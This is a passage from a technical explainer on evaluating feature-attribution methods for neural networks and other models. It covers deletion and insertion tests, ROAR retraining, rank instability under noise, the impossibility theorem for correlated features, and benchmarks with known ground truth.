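Under deletion, the order of the methods changed drastically from one replacement scheme to another. Under insertion, it changed much less. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by comparing its internal response to that image with its response to the most similar ordinary image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was highly unusual, while 80% of the deletion score came from steps at which it was still fairly ordinary. Insertion's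 more stable ranking may therefore not be a good enough reason to prefer it.

Their explanation is that insertion starts from a completely replaced image, so it favors whichever method returns the network to familiar input in the fewest steps. If so, the stable order partly reflects how the network handles unfamiliar images. The insertion order varied more with the replacement scheme on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, than on ResNet50.

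None of the 11 schemes removed the information while keeping the images ordinary, and the schemes that removed more information produced stranger images. Even when images were made up entirely of replacement values, the network confidently assigned most of them to some class.

### Finding a better replacement

Picard and colleagues proposed choosing a replacement image for each model. They searched for an image that brings the activations in the network's last hidden layer to zero, so that the final layer receives no signal. To keep the result image-like, they fixed the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjusted only the phases. The resulting image removed information more efficiently than the standard schemes while staying closer to the training data. It also looked very different for each of the nine networks they tested.

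This improves the trade-off but doesn't show which attribution method is best. Counting an input as "deleted" when the network's final activations are empty is one reasonable definition, and the linear example shows that other methods can score better under other definitions. Each network also needs its own replacement, which makes it harder to compare explanations between networks.

Another idea is *inpainting*, in which a generative model fills the deleted region with realistic content. Picard and colleagues object to this, using the example of a classifier that recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. A good attribution ranks the snow first. But when the test deletes the snow, the generative model fills in more snow and the classifier's output stays high, so the faithful ranking gets a bad score. In another example, two attribution methods deleted quite different sets of pixels, but the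 generative model rebuilt nearly the same picture from both, so the two methods would get similar scores.

### Retraining the model

If the trouble is that the model has never seen altered images, one can train it on them. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the dataset, including the training images.
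2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, say 50%.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
4. Repeat with other shares. The faster the accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

ROAR rated many popular attribution methods no better than random, which may be due to the methods or to the test. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because it tests a retrained model instead of the one that the attributions describe. The retrained model can use evidence that the original did not use. For example, if an animal's ears and tail each identify it and the original model used only the ears, a perfect attribution will rank the ears first. After the ears are removed, the retrained model will use the tail, so its accuracy will barely fall and the attribution will score poorly.

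The deleted area can also reveal the answer by its shape or position. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made two versions of the dataset, each with 70% of the pixels altered in every image. The first version covered a circle in the center, where the object usually is. The second covered the center and a small patch near the edge, whose position depended on the class. Both removed the informative part of the image, but the model retrained on the first version reached an accuracy of 0.66, while the model retrained on the second reached 0.88 because it had learned to use the patch's position. Real attribution maps aren't designed to encode the class this way, but their shapes vary with the object. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy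 for Attribution Methods* (2022) identified the same kind of information leak and tried to reduce it with a better choice of replacement values.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) identifies a further flaw in ROAR. ROAR sorts features by signed score, so it removes those that count against the predicted class last, even if their scores are large in magnitude. Such features can still be highly informative. Suppose that wheels raise a network's score for "car" by 1 and its score for "truck" by 2. If the two classes were otherwise tied, wheels would lower the probability of "car" from 50% to 27%. Wheels therefore get a negative attribution in pictures of cars and a positive one in pictures of trucks. ROAR deletes the wheels from the trucks but leaves them on the cars, so the retrained model can learn that anything with wheels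 is a car.

Sorting by absolute size removes this problem. Cai and colleagues also suggest reversing the test, so that it *keeps* the top-ranked features and deletes the rest. A good ranking should then preserve accuracy, and features that the original model never used distort the result less. They retrain only the network's final layer, on 10% of the data and for a tenth of the usual training time, which makes the test about 100 times faster. Freezing the other layers also keeps the retrained model closer to the original.

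On three small image datasets with 90% of the features deleted, they reproduced ROAR's verdict that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random. When they kept the top features instead, integrated gradients consistently came first. For ImageNet, they measured the gap in accuracy between keeping the top features and removing them, averaged over different shares of deleted features. A random ranking would get about zero:

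| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

For theoretical reasons, Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and they count the small-dataset results as evidence that their test works. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they replace deleted features with the value that integrated gradients uses as its reference point, which automatically favors integrated gradients in a linear model. They would reply that using a different value also biases the test, because integrated gradients scores only have meaning relative to their reference point.

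The collapse of integrated gradients on SwinT is more persuasive because it contradicts what the researchers expected. They offer two possible explanations, one of which is that effects cancel out along the path from the reference to the input. For example, the function (x₁ − x₂)² stays at 0 along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features get a score of zero. Yet deleting either one alone would raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the path breaks the cancellation, which would explain why the smoothed version did well on both networks.

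### Combining curves and averaging over schemes

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposes a remedy that needs less computation, subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. The paper reports that this difference ranked attribution methods consistently across 40 replacement strategies. Møller and colleagues scored Ra-NEM by the same difference.

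Picard and colleagues couldn't reproduce that consistency. With 12 attribution methods and 10 schemes, the combined score was as unstable as its two components. They think the earlier study didn't include replacements that remove a lot of information.

The two-feature model suggests that the combined score can't be a general solution. Using sums instead of areas, the score under zero replacement is 0.38 with A first and −0.38 with H first. Under the noise that lowers each feature, it is −0.05 with A first and 0.05 with H first. Which order scores higher still depends on the replacement, because changing the replacement affects insertion and deletion in the same way. Subtracting one from the other can cancel effects of strangeness that both scores share, but it can't remove a real difference in what "deleted" means.

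A more modest remedy is to report several schemes. Wickstrøm and colleagues worry that researchers could try many settings and publish the one that favors their own method. This is hard to spot because deletion tests have at least three settings with several accepted options each, including how many pixels to delete per step. The researchers therefore propose ranking the attribution methods across many settings. In their MNIST example, averaging the ranks over noise and blur puts saliency first with 1.5, LRP second with 2 and Kernel SHAP last with 2.5. Averaging makes the result harder to manipulate, but it hides that LRP ranked first under one scheme and last under the other. Publishing the rank under each scheme next to the average requires no extra computation.

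Gevaert and colleagues advise the opposite, which is to choose one sensible replacement and stick to it. They found that scores on ImageNet under average-color, blur and random replacement correlated fairly well, at 0.75 to 0.87 for deletion and 0.54 to 0.89 for insertion. But they calculated these correlations separately for each attribution method, across images. A high value means that an image with a good score under one replacement tends to have a good score under another, but the attribution methods could still change order. For example, if switching from blur to random replacement worsened all of one method's scores by the same amount, that method could drop from first place to last and its correlation would still be 1.

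### Do insertion and deletion agree?

In a linear model, insertion and deletion have the same best ranking for any fixed replacement, but on real image classifiers they can give nearly opposite results. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared six attribution methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using average colors as the replacement and three differently trained networks. The Spearman correlations between the methods' deletion and insertion rankings work out to −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71. Grad-CAM was the only method to beat random on insertion and the only one to do worse than random on deletion. It usually gives a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer, but the version tested used the first, so this isn't a fair verdict on Grad-CAM. The disagreement between the two scores still goes well beyond that one method.

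The same pattern appears with larger images. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) tested 11 established methods on two networks and two datasets. In all four combinations, integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. On ImageNet with VGG16, its deletion score was 0.039, compared with 0.102 for Grad-CAM, but its insertion score was 0.098, compared with 0.453 for Grad-CAM.

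The texture of the maps likely explains this. Integrated gradients pick out scattered single pixels. Deleting them leaves dots across the image, which can quickly disrupt a prediction, but restoring them on a blank image gives the network nothing recognizable. Coarse maps highlight whole patches, which are much easier to recognize when restored. Gevaert and colleagues also saw coarse and fine maps do well on different tests, and suggested that the two kinds may need different forms of evaluation.

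The advice to run only one direction of the deletion test is based on correlations across images within each attribution method, so the two directions could still rank the methods differently.

Nielsen and colleagues concluded that neither test is reliable and proposed one that replaces no pixels. It repeatedly adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image and records how fast accuracy falls. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat a random baseline on this test. This is expected because the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change has the most effect. The test avoids abrupt replacements, but it too measures something different, the model's sensitivity to small changes.

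Gevaert and colleagues also checked whether each test orders the attribution methods consistently from image to image. They used *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure of agreement between raters, with each image acting as one rater:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Consistency is 1 if every image gives the same order of methods and 0 if the orders are random. Most tests had low consistency, and insertion was among the lowest on nearly all eight datasets. Consistency was usually highest on the two datasets with the smallest images. Low values may come from noise in the test, or one method may really be better for some images and another for others. Either way, a comparison on a handful of images is weak evidence about which method is better overall. The better method also varied by dataset. DeepSHAP, a neural-network version of SHAP,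 scored better than DeepLIFT, a related method that takes less compute, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but it scored worse on most MNIST images.

### Reaching the same output by another route

Zhang and McMillan achieved excellent insertion scores with misleading rankings. They optimized the pixel ranking directly for insertion, using nested soft masks that keep from 10% to 90% of the image. On ImageNet, their maps had areas under the insertion curve of 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, while the best established methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. However, the maps were fragmented and noisy.

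To find out why, they identified the internal channels that supported the network's prediction for each intact image. They switched off one channel at a time, always the one whose loss lowered the predicted probability most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off. The established methods they compared kept 36% to 46% of their insertion scores, while the optimized maps kept 79% on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any method's score, so the drop came from losing those particular channels.

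The pixels that the optimized maps kept therefore produced the right class largely through channels that hadn't mattered for the original image. Zhang and McMillan call this *pathway rerouting*. In a more extreme check, they ran the optimization on completely black images, which contain no evidence for any class, and asked for a particular class. The networks predicted that class for at least 93% of the targets.

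Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimization step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. Under the strictest version, the surviving share fell to 36% on VGG16 and 42% on ResNet50, and the black-image trick almost never worked. The insertion areas, 0.512 and 0.590, were still above those of the established methods, but only slightly, so most of the original advantage had come from rerouting.

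Deletion would have signaled a problem in this case, because the optimized maps had the worst deletion areas in the comparison, or tied for worst. The internal check is also imperfect, since switching off channels may itself put the network in an unnatural state, and a similar check on a transformer failed to separate the optimized maps from two ordinary methods. Still, training on the insertion curve rewards rerouting in any method, including the two from 2026 described earlier, and a higher insertion area can't rule out rerouting.

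### What a good score supports

If an attribution method clearly beats random orderings in both insertion and deletion, on a few hundred images and under several replacement values, we can safely conclude that the model's output depends more on the features the method ranks highly than on features picked at random, for images like those. This result is enough to justify choosing the method over another that did worse on the same model, images and replacement values, and looking first at the top-ranked regions when the model makes a mistake. The ranking for any single image could still be wrong, and the result provides little evidence about the order of low-ranked features, which barely affect either curve.

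A good score also supports claims only about the model. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so deleting the second makes its predictions worse. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) showed that a deletion test assigns importance to such a feature, called a *suppressor variable*. The model depends on the second sensor, but it would be wrong to conclude that this sensor detects the signal.

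A score can support a more specific claim when the replacement values have a natural meaning. If a rejected loan applicant wants to know what set her apart from the typical applicant, the test should replace her values with average ones. If she wants to know what set her apart from the people who got loans, it should use the values of approved applicants. Setting her income and age to zero answers neither question, even if the score is good.

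## Why large scores are easier to rank than small ones

Deletion and insertion tests provide little information about the order of low-ranked features, and that order is also more likely to be wrong than the order of high-ranked ones. Attribution scores usually contain some noise, either from random sampling in the attribution method or from randomness in training the model. This noise is more likely to change the order of features whose true scores are close together, and small scores are usually closer together than large ones.

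### The chance that two features swap

Suppose the true score of one feature is ahead of another's by some gap. Each estimated score varies around its true value with standard deviation σ (the noise), and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Normal errors are a reasonable assumption for scores that average many samples, and Goldwasser and Hooker base their significance tests on it. The difference between the two estimates then has a mean equal to the gap and a standard deviation of σ√2, because the variances of independent errors add up. The features swap places when this difference falls below zero:

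$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\text{gap}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The chance of a swap is 0.5 when the gap is zero, 0.24 when it equals the noise, 0.08 when it is twice the noise, and 0.002 when it is four times the noise.

Large scores are easier to rank only because the gaps between them tend to be larger. The formula contains the gap but not the scores, so with the same noise, features scoring 0.40 and 0.39 are as likely to swap ranks as features scoring 0.05 and 0.04.

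In the eight-feature model, noise of 0.02 per score gives these results:

| Neighboring pair | Gap | Chance of a swap | Samples needed per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.18 | about 1 in 10 billion | 10 |
| B, C | 0.09 | 0.0007 | 38 |
| C, D | 0.05 | 0.04 | 123 |
| D, E | 0.02 | 0.24 | 769 |
| E, F | 0.01 | 0.36 | 3,074 |
| F, G | 0.01 | 0.36 | 3,074 |
| G, H | 0.02 | 0.24 | 769 |

On average, a run puts 1.24 of the seven neighboring pairs in the wrong order, and the top three pairs account for only 0.04 of that.

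The last column assumes that the noise of 0.02 comes from averaging 100 samples, so that a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.2. It uses a formula that Goldwasser and Hooker give for the number of samples needed to separate two features:

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\text{gap}}\right)^2 (s_i^2 + s_j^2)$$

where *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the standard deviations of single samples, and *z* is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. With this many samples, the chance of a swap is down to 2.5%. Goldwasser and Hooker treat the result as a minimum and suggest adding about 10%.

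The number of samples needed to separate two scores is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between them, so half the gap requires four times the samples. The gap between E and F is 18 times smaller than the gap between A and B, so separating E from F takes 324 times as many samples. A number of samples that is more than enough to rank the top inputs can therefore be far too few to rank the bottom ones.

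### How far down the ranking stays exactly right

Harvard came first in one world university ranking every year from 2005 to 2008, while New York University came 56th, 43rd, 49th and 40th. Hall and Miller (2010) use this example in *Modeling the Variability of Rankings* to introduce the general question of how many places from the top will all be exactly right when *p* items are ranked by noisy averages of *n* observations each. For attributions, the items are features, and the observations can be random samples, rows of data or retrained models.

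Whether large scores are easier to rank depends on how the true scores are spread. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a score exceeds *x* is *e*⁻ˣ. The gap between the *j*-th largest score and the next one then averages 1/*j*. This gap is the smallest of the amounts by which the top *j* scores exceed the score in place *j* + 1. Those amounts are again exponential with mean 1, and the smallest of *j* such amounts averages 1/*j*. The largest score therefore exceeds the second largest by 1 on average, while the tenth exceeds the eleventh by 0.1.

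Averaging *n* observations leaves noise of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the noise in a single observation. A swap is likely only when a gap happens to be about as small as the noise, and the chance of such a small gap grows in proportion to *j*. With normal noise, the chance that places *j* and *j* + 1 swap works out to about

$$\frac{j\,s}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

as long as this is small. Adding up these chances from place 1 to place *J* gives the expected number of swaps:

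$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{j\,s}{\sqrt{\pi n}} \approx \frac{J^2 s}{2\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

This number stays fixed as *n* grows if *J*² grows in proportion to √*n*, so the reliable depth *J* grows like *n*^(1/4). Making the reliable part of the ranking ten times as deep therefore takes 10,000 times as much data.

Hall and Miller prove that *n*^(1/4) is the dividing line for exponential scores, and that other distributions with similarly thin tails, such as the normal, change it only by a logarithmic factor. In their simulations with *s* = 3.5, first place was wrong 9.1% of the time at *n* = 500 and 0.9% of the time at *n* = 50,000, very close to the 8.8% and 0.88% that the expression above gives. Their simulations also agree with the *n*^(1/4) dividing line. When the number of places they checked grew like *n*^0.15, the chance that all of those places were right rose from 76% to 89% between the same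 two values of *n*. With growth like *n*^0.25, the chance varied between 33% and 43% with no clear trend, and with growth like *n*^0.35, it fell from 6% to 0.1%.

The number of items hardly matters in this case, because adding more items raises the top scores without changing the gaps between them. Hall and Miller checked this on gene data from 62 samples of colon tissue, ranking 2,000 genes by how well each separated tumors from normal tissue. By resampling the data, they estimated that even with 250 samples, the chance of finding the right top four genes, in any order, would be only 19% with all 2,000 genes and 18% with a random 500 of them.

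If the true scores have a heavy tail, so that a few of them tower over the rest, the number of items does matter. When the chance of exceeding *x* falls like *x*^(−α), the reliable depth grows like

$$\left(n^{\alpha/2}\,p\right)^{1/(2\alpha+1)}$$

A smaller α means a heavier tail. With heavy-tailed scores, adding items makes more of the top places reliable, because the largest scores are very far apart when there are many items. In a simulation with α = 4 and *n* = 50,000, the top nine places were all correct more than 90% of the time, while with exponential scores only the top five were similarly reliable. But the exponent of *n* in this formula is always below 1/4, so reliability still improves slowly with more data per item.

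These results apply as *n* and *p* grow, so they are only a rough guide for a model with 20 features. The standard is also strict, since one swap within the top ten counts as a failure even if the ten features are the right ones. Still, real attribution rankings can be reliable for just as few places. On the 20-feature German Credit data, Goldwasser and Hooker could typically confirm only the first one or two places, depending on the significance level, and never more than six.

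### What the result assumes

The proofs assume that the true scores are independent draws from one smooth distribution, that the noise is about the same size for every item, and that the errors are independent between items. Hall and Miller describe independent errors as the hardest case. If every score had the same error, for example, the order would not change.

Attribution errors are not always independent. Kernel SHAP uses the same samples for all features, which can make their errors move together. But its scores must add up to a fixed total, so overestimating one feature means underestimating others. Caraker and colleagues show that when *m* equally noisy scores have a fixed sum, the variance of the difference between two of them is *m*/(*m* − 1) times what it would be if they were independent. The fixed sum therefore doubles the variance for two features but adds only 14% for eight.

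Unequal noise is a bigger problem. Kenney (2019), in *Consistency of Ranking Estimators*, warns that when some items have much noisier estimates than others, sorting by the raw estimates puts many false positives near the top. Suppose feature H, which has a true score of 0.02, has noise of 0.15 while the other features still have 0.02. H would then rank above C, which has a true score of 0.13, about 39% of the time, because a large error in either direction gives H a large absolute score. Sorting by statistical significance instead favors items with plenty of data, even if they matter less. Noise differs between features in practice. In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's explanations of a model that predicts income from census data, the score for occupation was much noisier than the others.

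### Why the middle can be worse than the bottom

Hall and Miller's main result applies to the end of a ranking where the scores spread out. If scores spread out at both ends, as in a normal distribution, the bottom is as reliable as the top. But absolute attribution scores can't go below zero, and many of them pile up just above it. Hall and Miller prove that the ranking is much less reliable in this case. If *p* scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighboring scores are only about 1/*p* apart, while the noise with *n* observations per item is about 1/√*n*. Once *p* is much larger than √*n*, even the last place is almost certain to be wrong. With 10,000 observations per item, this starts to happen at around 100 items.

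A long tail of features that contribute nothing disrupts the order of the smallest real contributions but has almost no effect on the top of the ranking. For example, we can add 39 such features to the eight-feature model, for a total of 47. Every score has noise of 0.02, and the ranking sorts scores by absolute size. On average, 14 of the added features rank above H, about 6 above G and 0.2 above D. Practically none rank above C.

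In this example, useless features have as much noise as useful ones, but in practice they often have less. If the model ignores a feature, adding it never changes the output, so a Shapley value computed by averaging sampled changes is exactly zero in every run. In a linear model, all of the noise comes from the random stand-in values and is proportional to the feature's weight, so features with small weights tend to have both small scores and little noise.

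When two features have different amounts of noise, the σ√2 in the swap formula becomes √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²). If the noise in each score is 25% of the score itself, the eight-feature model gives:

| Neighboring pair | A, B | B, C | C, D | D, E | E, F | F, G | G, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.02 for every score | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Noise of 25% of the score | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

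When noise is proportional to the score, how easily two inputs can be ordered depends only on the ratio of their scores. The last pair, G and H, becomes the easiest to order because G's score is twice H's. The middle pairs are the hardest.

Features in the middle are also ranked unreliably because they can move up or down, while the top feature can only move down and the bottom feature can only move up. Even when every score has the same noise of 0.02, F is in 1.01 wrongly ordered pairs on average, compared with 0.48 for H, which has features with similar scores on only one side.

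The same pattern appears in rankings unrelated to attribution. *Dynamics of ranking* (Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues, 2021) followed 30 rankings over time, including cities by population, words by frequency and scientists by citations. When few items entered or left the list, the top and bottom were about equally stable. For example, Birmingham and Nairn remained the most and least populous local authority areas in the paper's British data throughout the 20th century. When many items entered and left, only the top was stable.

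They reproduced these patterns with a model that has no scores at all. In its simplest form, the model repeatedly picks a random item and moves it to a random place. An item that is a fraction *r* of the way down the list moves up one place when something above it jumps below it, which happens with probability *r*(1 − *r*). It moves down one place with the same probability. The spread of its rank after many steps is therefore proportional to

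$$\sqrt{r(1-r)}$$

which is 0.5 in the middle of the list but only 0.22 at 5% from either end. A complete ranking of a fixed set of features resembles the lists that few items enter or leave. A top-20 list taken from 1,000 features resembles the other kind, because features keep crossing the cutoff, so its last places have no such protection.

Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, tested how much of this pattern appears when the scores are meaningless. Singh ranked 21 methods for building attention into neural networks (and some alternatives to attention) rather than features. Each method received scores from 1 to 10 for efficiency, expressiveness and interpretability, and Singh then randomly raised or lowered each score by one point or left it unchanged. With all three scores weighted equally, the three methods tied for last place moved by more than one rank in 37% of 200,000 repetitions.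 Most methods in the middle did so in 65% to 80% of them.

Singh then replaced the real scores with random ones drawn from the same range of values and repeated the procedure. In this *null model*, the chance of moving by more than one rank was 33% to 36% in first place, 70% to 78% in the middle and 28% to 29% in last place. The random scores produced nearly the same pattern as the real ones. Singh attributes most of it to ranks at the ends being able to move only one way. Another likely cause is that the sum of three random scores is more often average than extreme, which crowds the middle of the list. So last places that hardly move from run to run aren't enough to show that an attribution method can tell those features apart. The same comparison with random scores would be a useful check on measurements of stability by rank.

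### When the true gap is zero

In the cases so far, more samples could eventually put any two features with different true scores in the right order. But more samples can't settle which of two interchangeable features matters more across equally good models. They will show which feature one model relies on more, but the next model may rely more on the other. The two features' average scores across models are equal, so each has a 1/2 chance of ranking above the other in any given model, even if both are at the top of the ranking.

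How strongly a single model favors one of two correlated features depends on how it was trained. *Gradient boosting* builds a model from many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how the first tree's choice between the two features leads to a large difference in their scores. Whichever feature that tree happens to use, it removes part of the signal they share. The remaining errors favor that feature in later trees, so it ends up with most of the credit.

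In an idealized analysis, *The Attribution Impossibility* by Caraker and colleagues finds that the favored feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the ratio is 5.3. In their simulations at that correlation, boosted models split on the favored feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as on the others, depending on tree depth, so the formula overstates the effect. A random forest trains its trees independently, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, is at the other extreme, since in their analysis it keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the rest.

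### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it never puts one feature above another that the model scores higher.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

According to the theorem, if one model scores feature *j* above feature *k* and another scores *k* above *j*, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to all the models. Caraker and colleagues call this disagreement the *Rashomon property*.

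The proof is that a complete ranking must put *j* and *k* in some order, and a stable ranking must have that same order for both models, but the scores from one model give the opposite order.

The definition of "faithful" above is weaker than the paper's formal one, which requires a ranking to reproduce every difference between two scores. Under the formal definition, the ranking must put *j* above *k* for the first model and *k* above *j* for the second, which is a contradiction even without completeness. A tie would also be unfaithful. But Caraker and colleagues treat a tie as acceptable in their discussion of remedies, because it leaves the order unspecified. The weaker definition also allows ties, and under it the proof needs all three properties.

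Although the proof doesn't use correlation, correlated features matter because they make it easier to create models that rank features differently. If two features are exactly interchangeable in the data, one can take any model in which their scores differ and swap the two inputs. The new model predicts just as well, but the two features' scores are reversed.

For two features to change order often, they must be similarly important as well as highly correlated. In the breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance came out in opposite orders only 2% of the time. Caraker and colleagues also tested loan data from Lending Club and found three pairs of correlated features, none of them unstable.

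The swap formula also covers near ties. In the same breast cancer data, the pair that disagreed 48% of the time is a tumor's worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98. Their average scores are 0.940 and 0.901, a gap of about 0.15 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores across models. The formula predicts that 44% of models will put the pair in the wrong order, and 45% did.

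### The survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they counted the models that ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. They classed a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20) reversed the majority order for at least one such pair.

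Of the 77 datasets, 71 had at least one pair with a correlation that high, and 52 (68%) were unstable. Of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features, 12 were unstable, compared with 40 of the 43 datasets with 20 or more.

The 68% figure counts every dataset with at least one unstable pair, meaning two features whose order retraining could reverse. That pair could be anywhere in the ranking, so the figure doesn't mean that first place is arbitrary in 68% of datasets. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, many of them probably among the low-scoring features, where even a little noise causes swaps. In a related test on images of handwritten digits, 572 of the 2,016 pairs were unstable, and many of the 64 features had almost no importance. The survey shows that a complete ranking usually contains some order that retraining could reverse, but not how often this affects the features people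 act on.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. They give the chance of detecting a pair with 10% disagreement as 60% in one passage and 32% in another. These figures match the chances that at least two and at least three of the 20 models disagree, and the survey's rule requires three. But luck can also make a dataset look less stable than it is. If a pair's true disagreement rate is 5%, there is an 8% chance that at least three models disagree. Among 30 independent pairs like that, the chance that at least one meets the threshold is about 90%. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

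The result held under more than one training setup. On eight of the datasets, three different settings gave instability rates of 50% to 75%. But the instability does require some randomness in training. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models they trained on the breast cancer data gave the same ranking. Instability returned when they trained each model on a different 80% of the data.

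### Giving up one of the properties

Giving up stability means using each model's own ranking, so an explanation may change when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on which model was used to explain it.

Giving up faithfulness means using the same order for every model, such as always listing salary before bonus. If the two features are exactly interchangeable, this order is wrong for half of the models, and the reverse order would be wrong just as often.

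Giving up completeness means reporting some features as tied. A tie among five features leaves 120 possible orders unresolved, but if the features are interchangeable, each order is equally likely when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues recommend finding ties by averaging scores over many retrained models. In practice, interchangeable features will rarely have exactly equal averages, so the analyst still has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

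Dropping one of two near-duplicate features also removes the disagreement between models, but it changes the model and may lose useful information. Fixing the random seed makes the ranking repeatable, but only because it produces the same model every time.

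## Tests on models where the important features are known

Deletion and insertion tests score a ranking by how the model's output changes, which depends on the replacement value. A more direct approach is to decide in advance which features matter and check whether an attribution method finds them. Researchers do this by generating artificial data, or by altering real data so that only certain features can predict the outcome.

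When the relevant features are known, an experiment can test whether a method ranks them above the irrelevant ones, and sometimes also whether it puts them in the right order. It can't test the order of the irrelevant features, because no correct order exists. A correlation over the whole ranking combines all three comparisons. For example, one dataset in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has 20 features, of which 5 are relevant. Of the 190 pairs of features, 10 are between relevant features, 75 are between a relevant and an irrelevant one, and 105 are between irrelevant ones. If two methods both rank the five relevant features perfectly and put the rest in independent random orders, their expected Kendall correlation is only 85/190, or about 0.45.

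### Does the model use the planted features?

The test is only fair if the model relies on the features that the researchers planted. Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Julie Shah guaranteed this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022). They reassigned the labels of real images at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label, and then altered each image according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark. With two equally common labels, a model that ignored the alteration would be right only half the time on new images, so a model with nearly perfect accuracy must be using it. The researchers tested several kinds of attribution this way and reported failures. High accuracy shows only that the model uses the altered region, not which pixels within it matter most, so this method can't test how an attribution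 ranks the pixels of a watermark.

Other designs give less certainty about which features the model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds don't predict the class, so highlighting them is an error. But a network might recognize a square from one corner, and a faithful attribution would then leave out most of the area that counts as correct.

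Weak features are a bigger problem, because a model can ignore them at almost no cost. In one simulation by Koenen and Wright, the outcome is the sum of 12 effects and some noise with a variance of 1. Four features have a coefficient of 0.1, four have 0.4 and four have 1, and each feature has a variance close to 1. In the linear version, the effects therefore have a total variance of about

$$4 \times (0.1^2 + 0.4^2 + 1^2) = 4.68$$

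and the best possible model explains 4.68/5.68, or 82%, of the variance in the outcome. The neural networks explained 81%, which looks like near-perfect learning. But the four weak features account for only 0.04 of the variance, so a network that ignored all four would also explain about 81% to 82%. If an attribution method gives those features scores near zero, high accuracy can't settle whether the method or the network missed them.

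One way to know which features a model relies on is to write the model by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with handcrafted models because equally accurate trained models may rely on different features. The eight-feature model above is also handcrafted. But an attribution method may work on simple handcrafted models and fail on trained networks.

Another solution is to train a model normally and then measure what it uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that matter in the data from those the model uses, and tests attributions against the latter. It builds on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-generated birds with six parts, such as a beak and wings. The true importance of a part is the change in the model's output when that part is removed. The training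 images include birds with missing parts, so the model is already familiar with such images when it is tested.

### Finding the relevant features

Koenen and Wright also tested whether attribution methods could find the 10 relevant features among 20. The relevant features all had the same strength, so the test doesn't measure how well the methods order them. For each of 1,000 test cases, they checked how many of the 10 were in the top 10 by absolute score. A random ranking would get half of them on average. They repeated this 500 times for each setting, with different amounts of training data.

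The plain gradient was nearly perfect when the effects were linear. Methods based on Shapley values were the most reliable overall and beat the gradient on nonlinear effects when there was plenty of training data. Methods that use a single reference, such as integrated gradients with the average as the reference, did noticeably worse.

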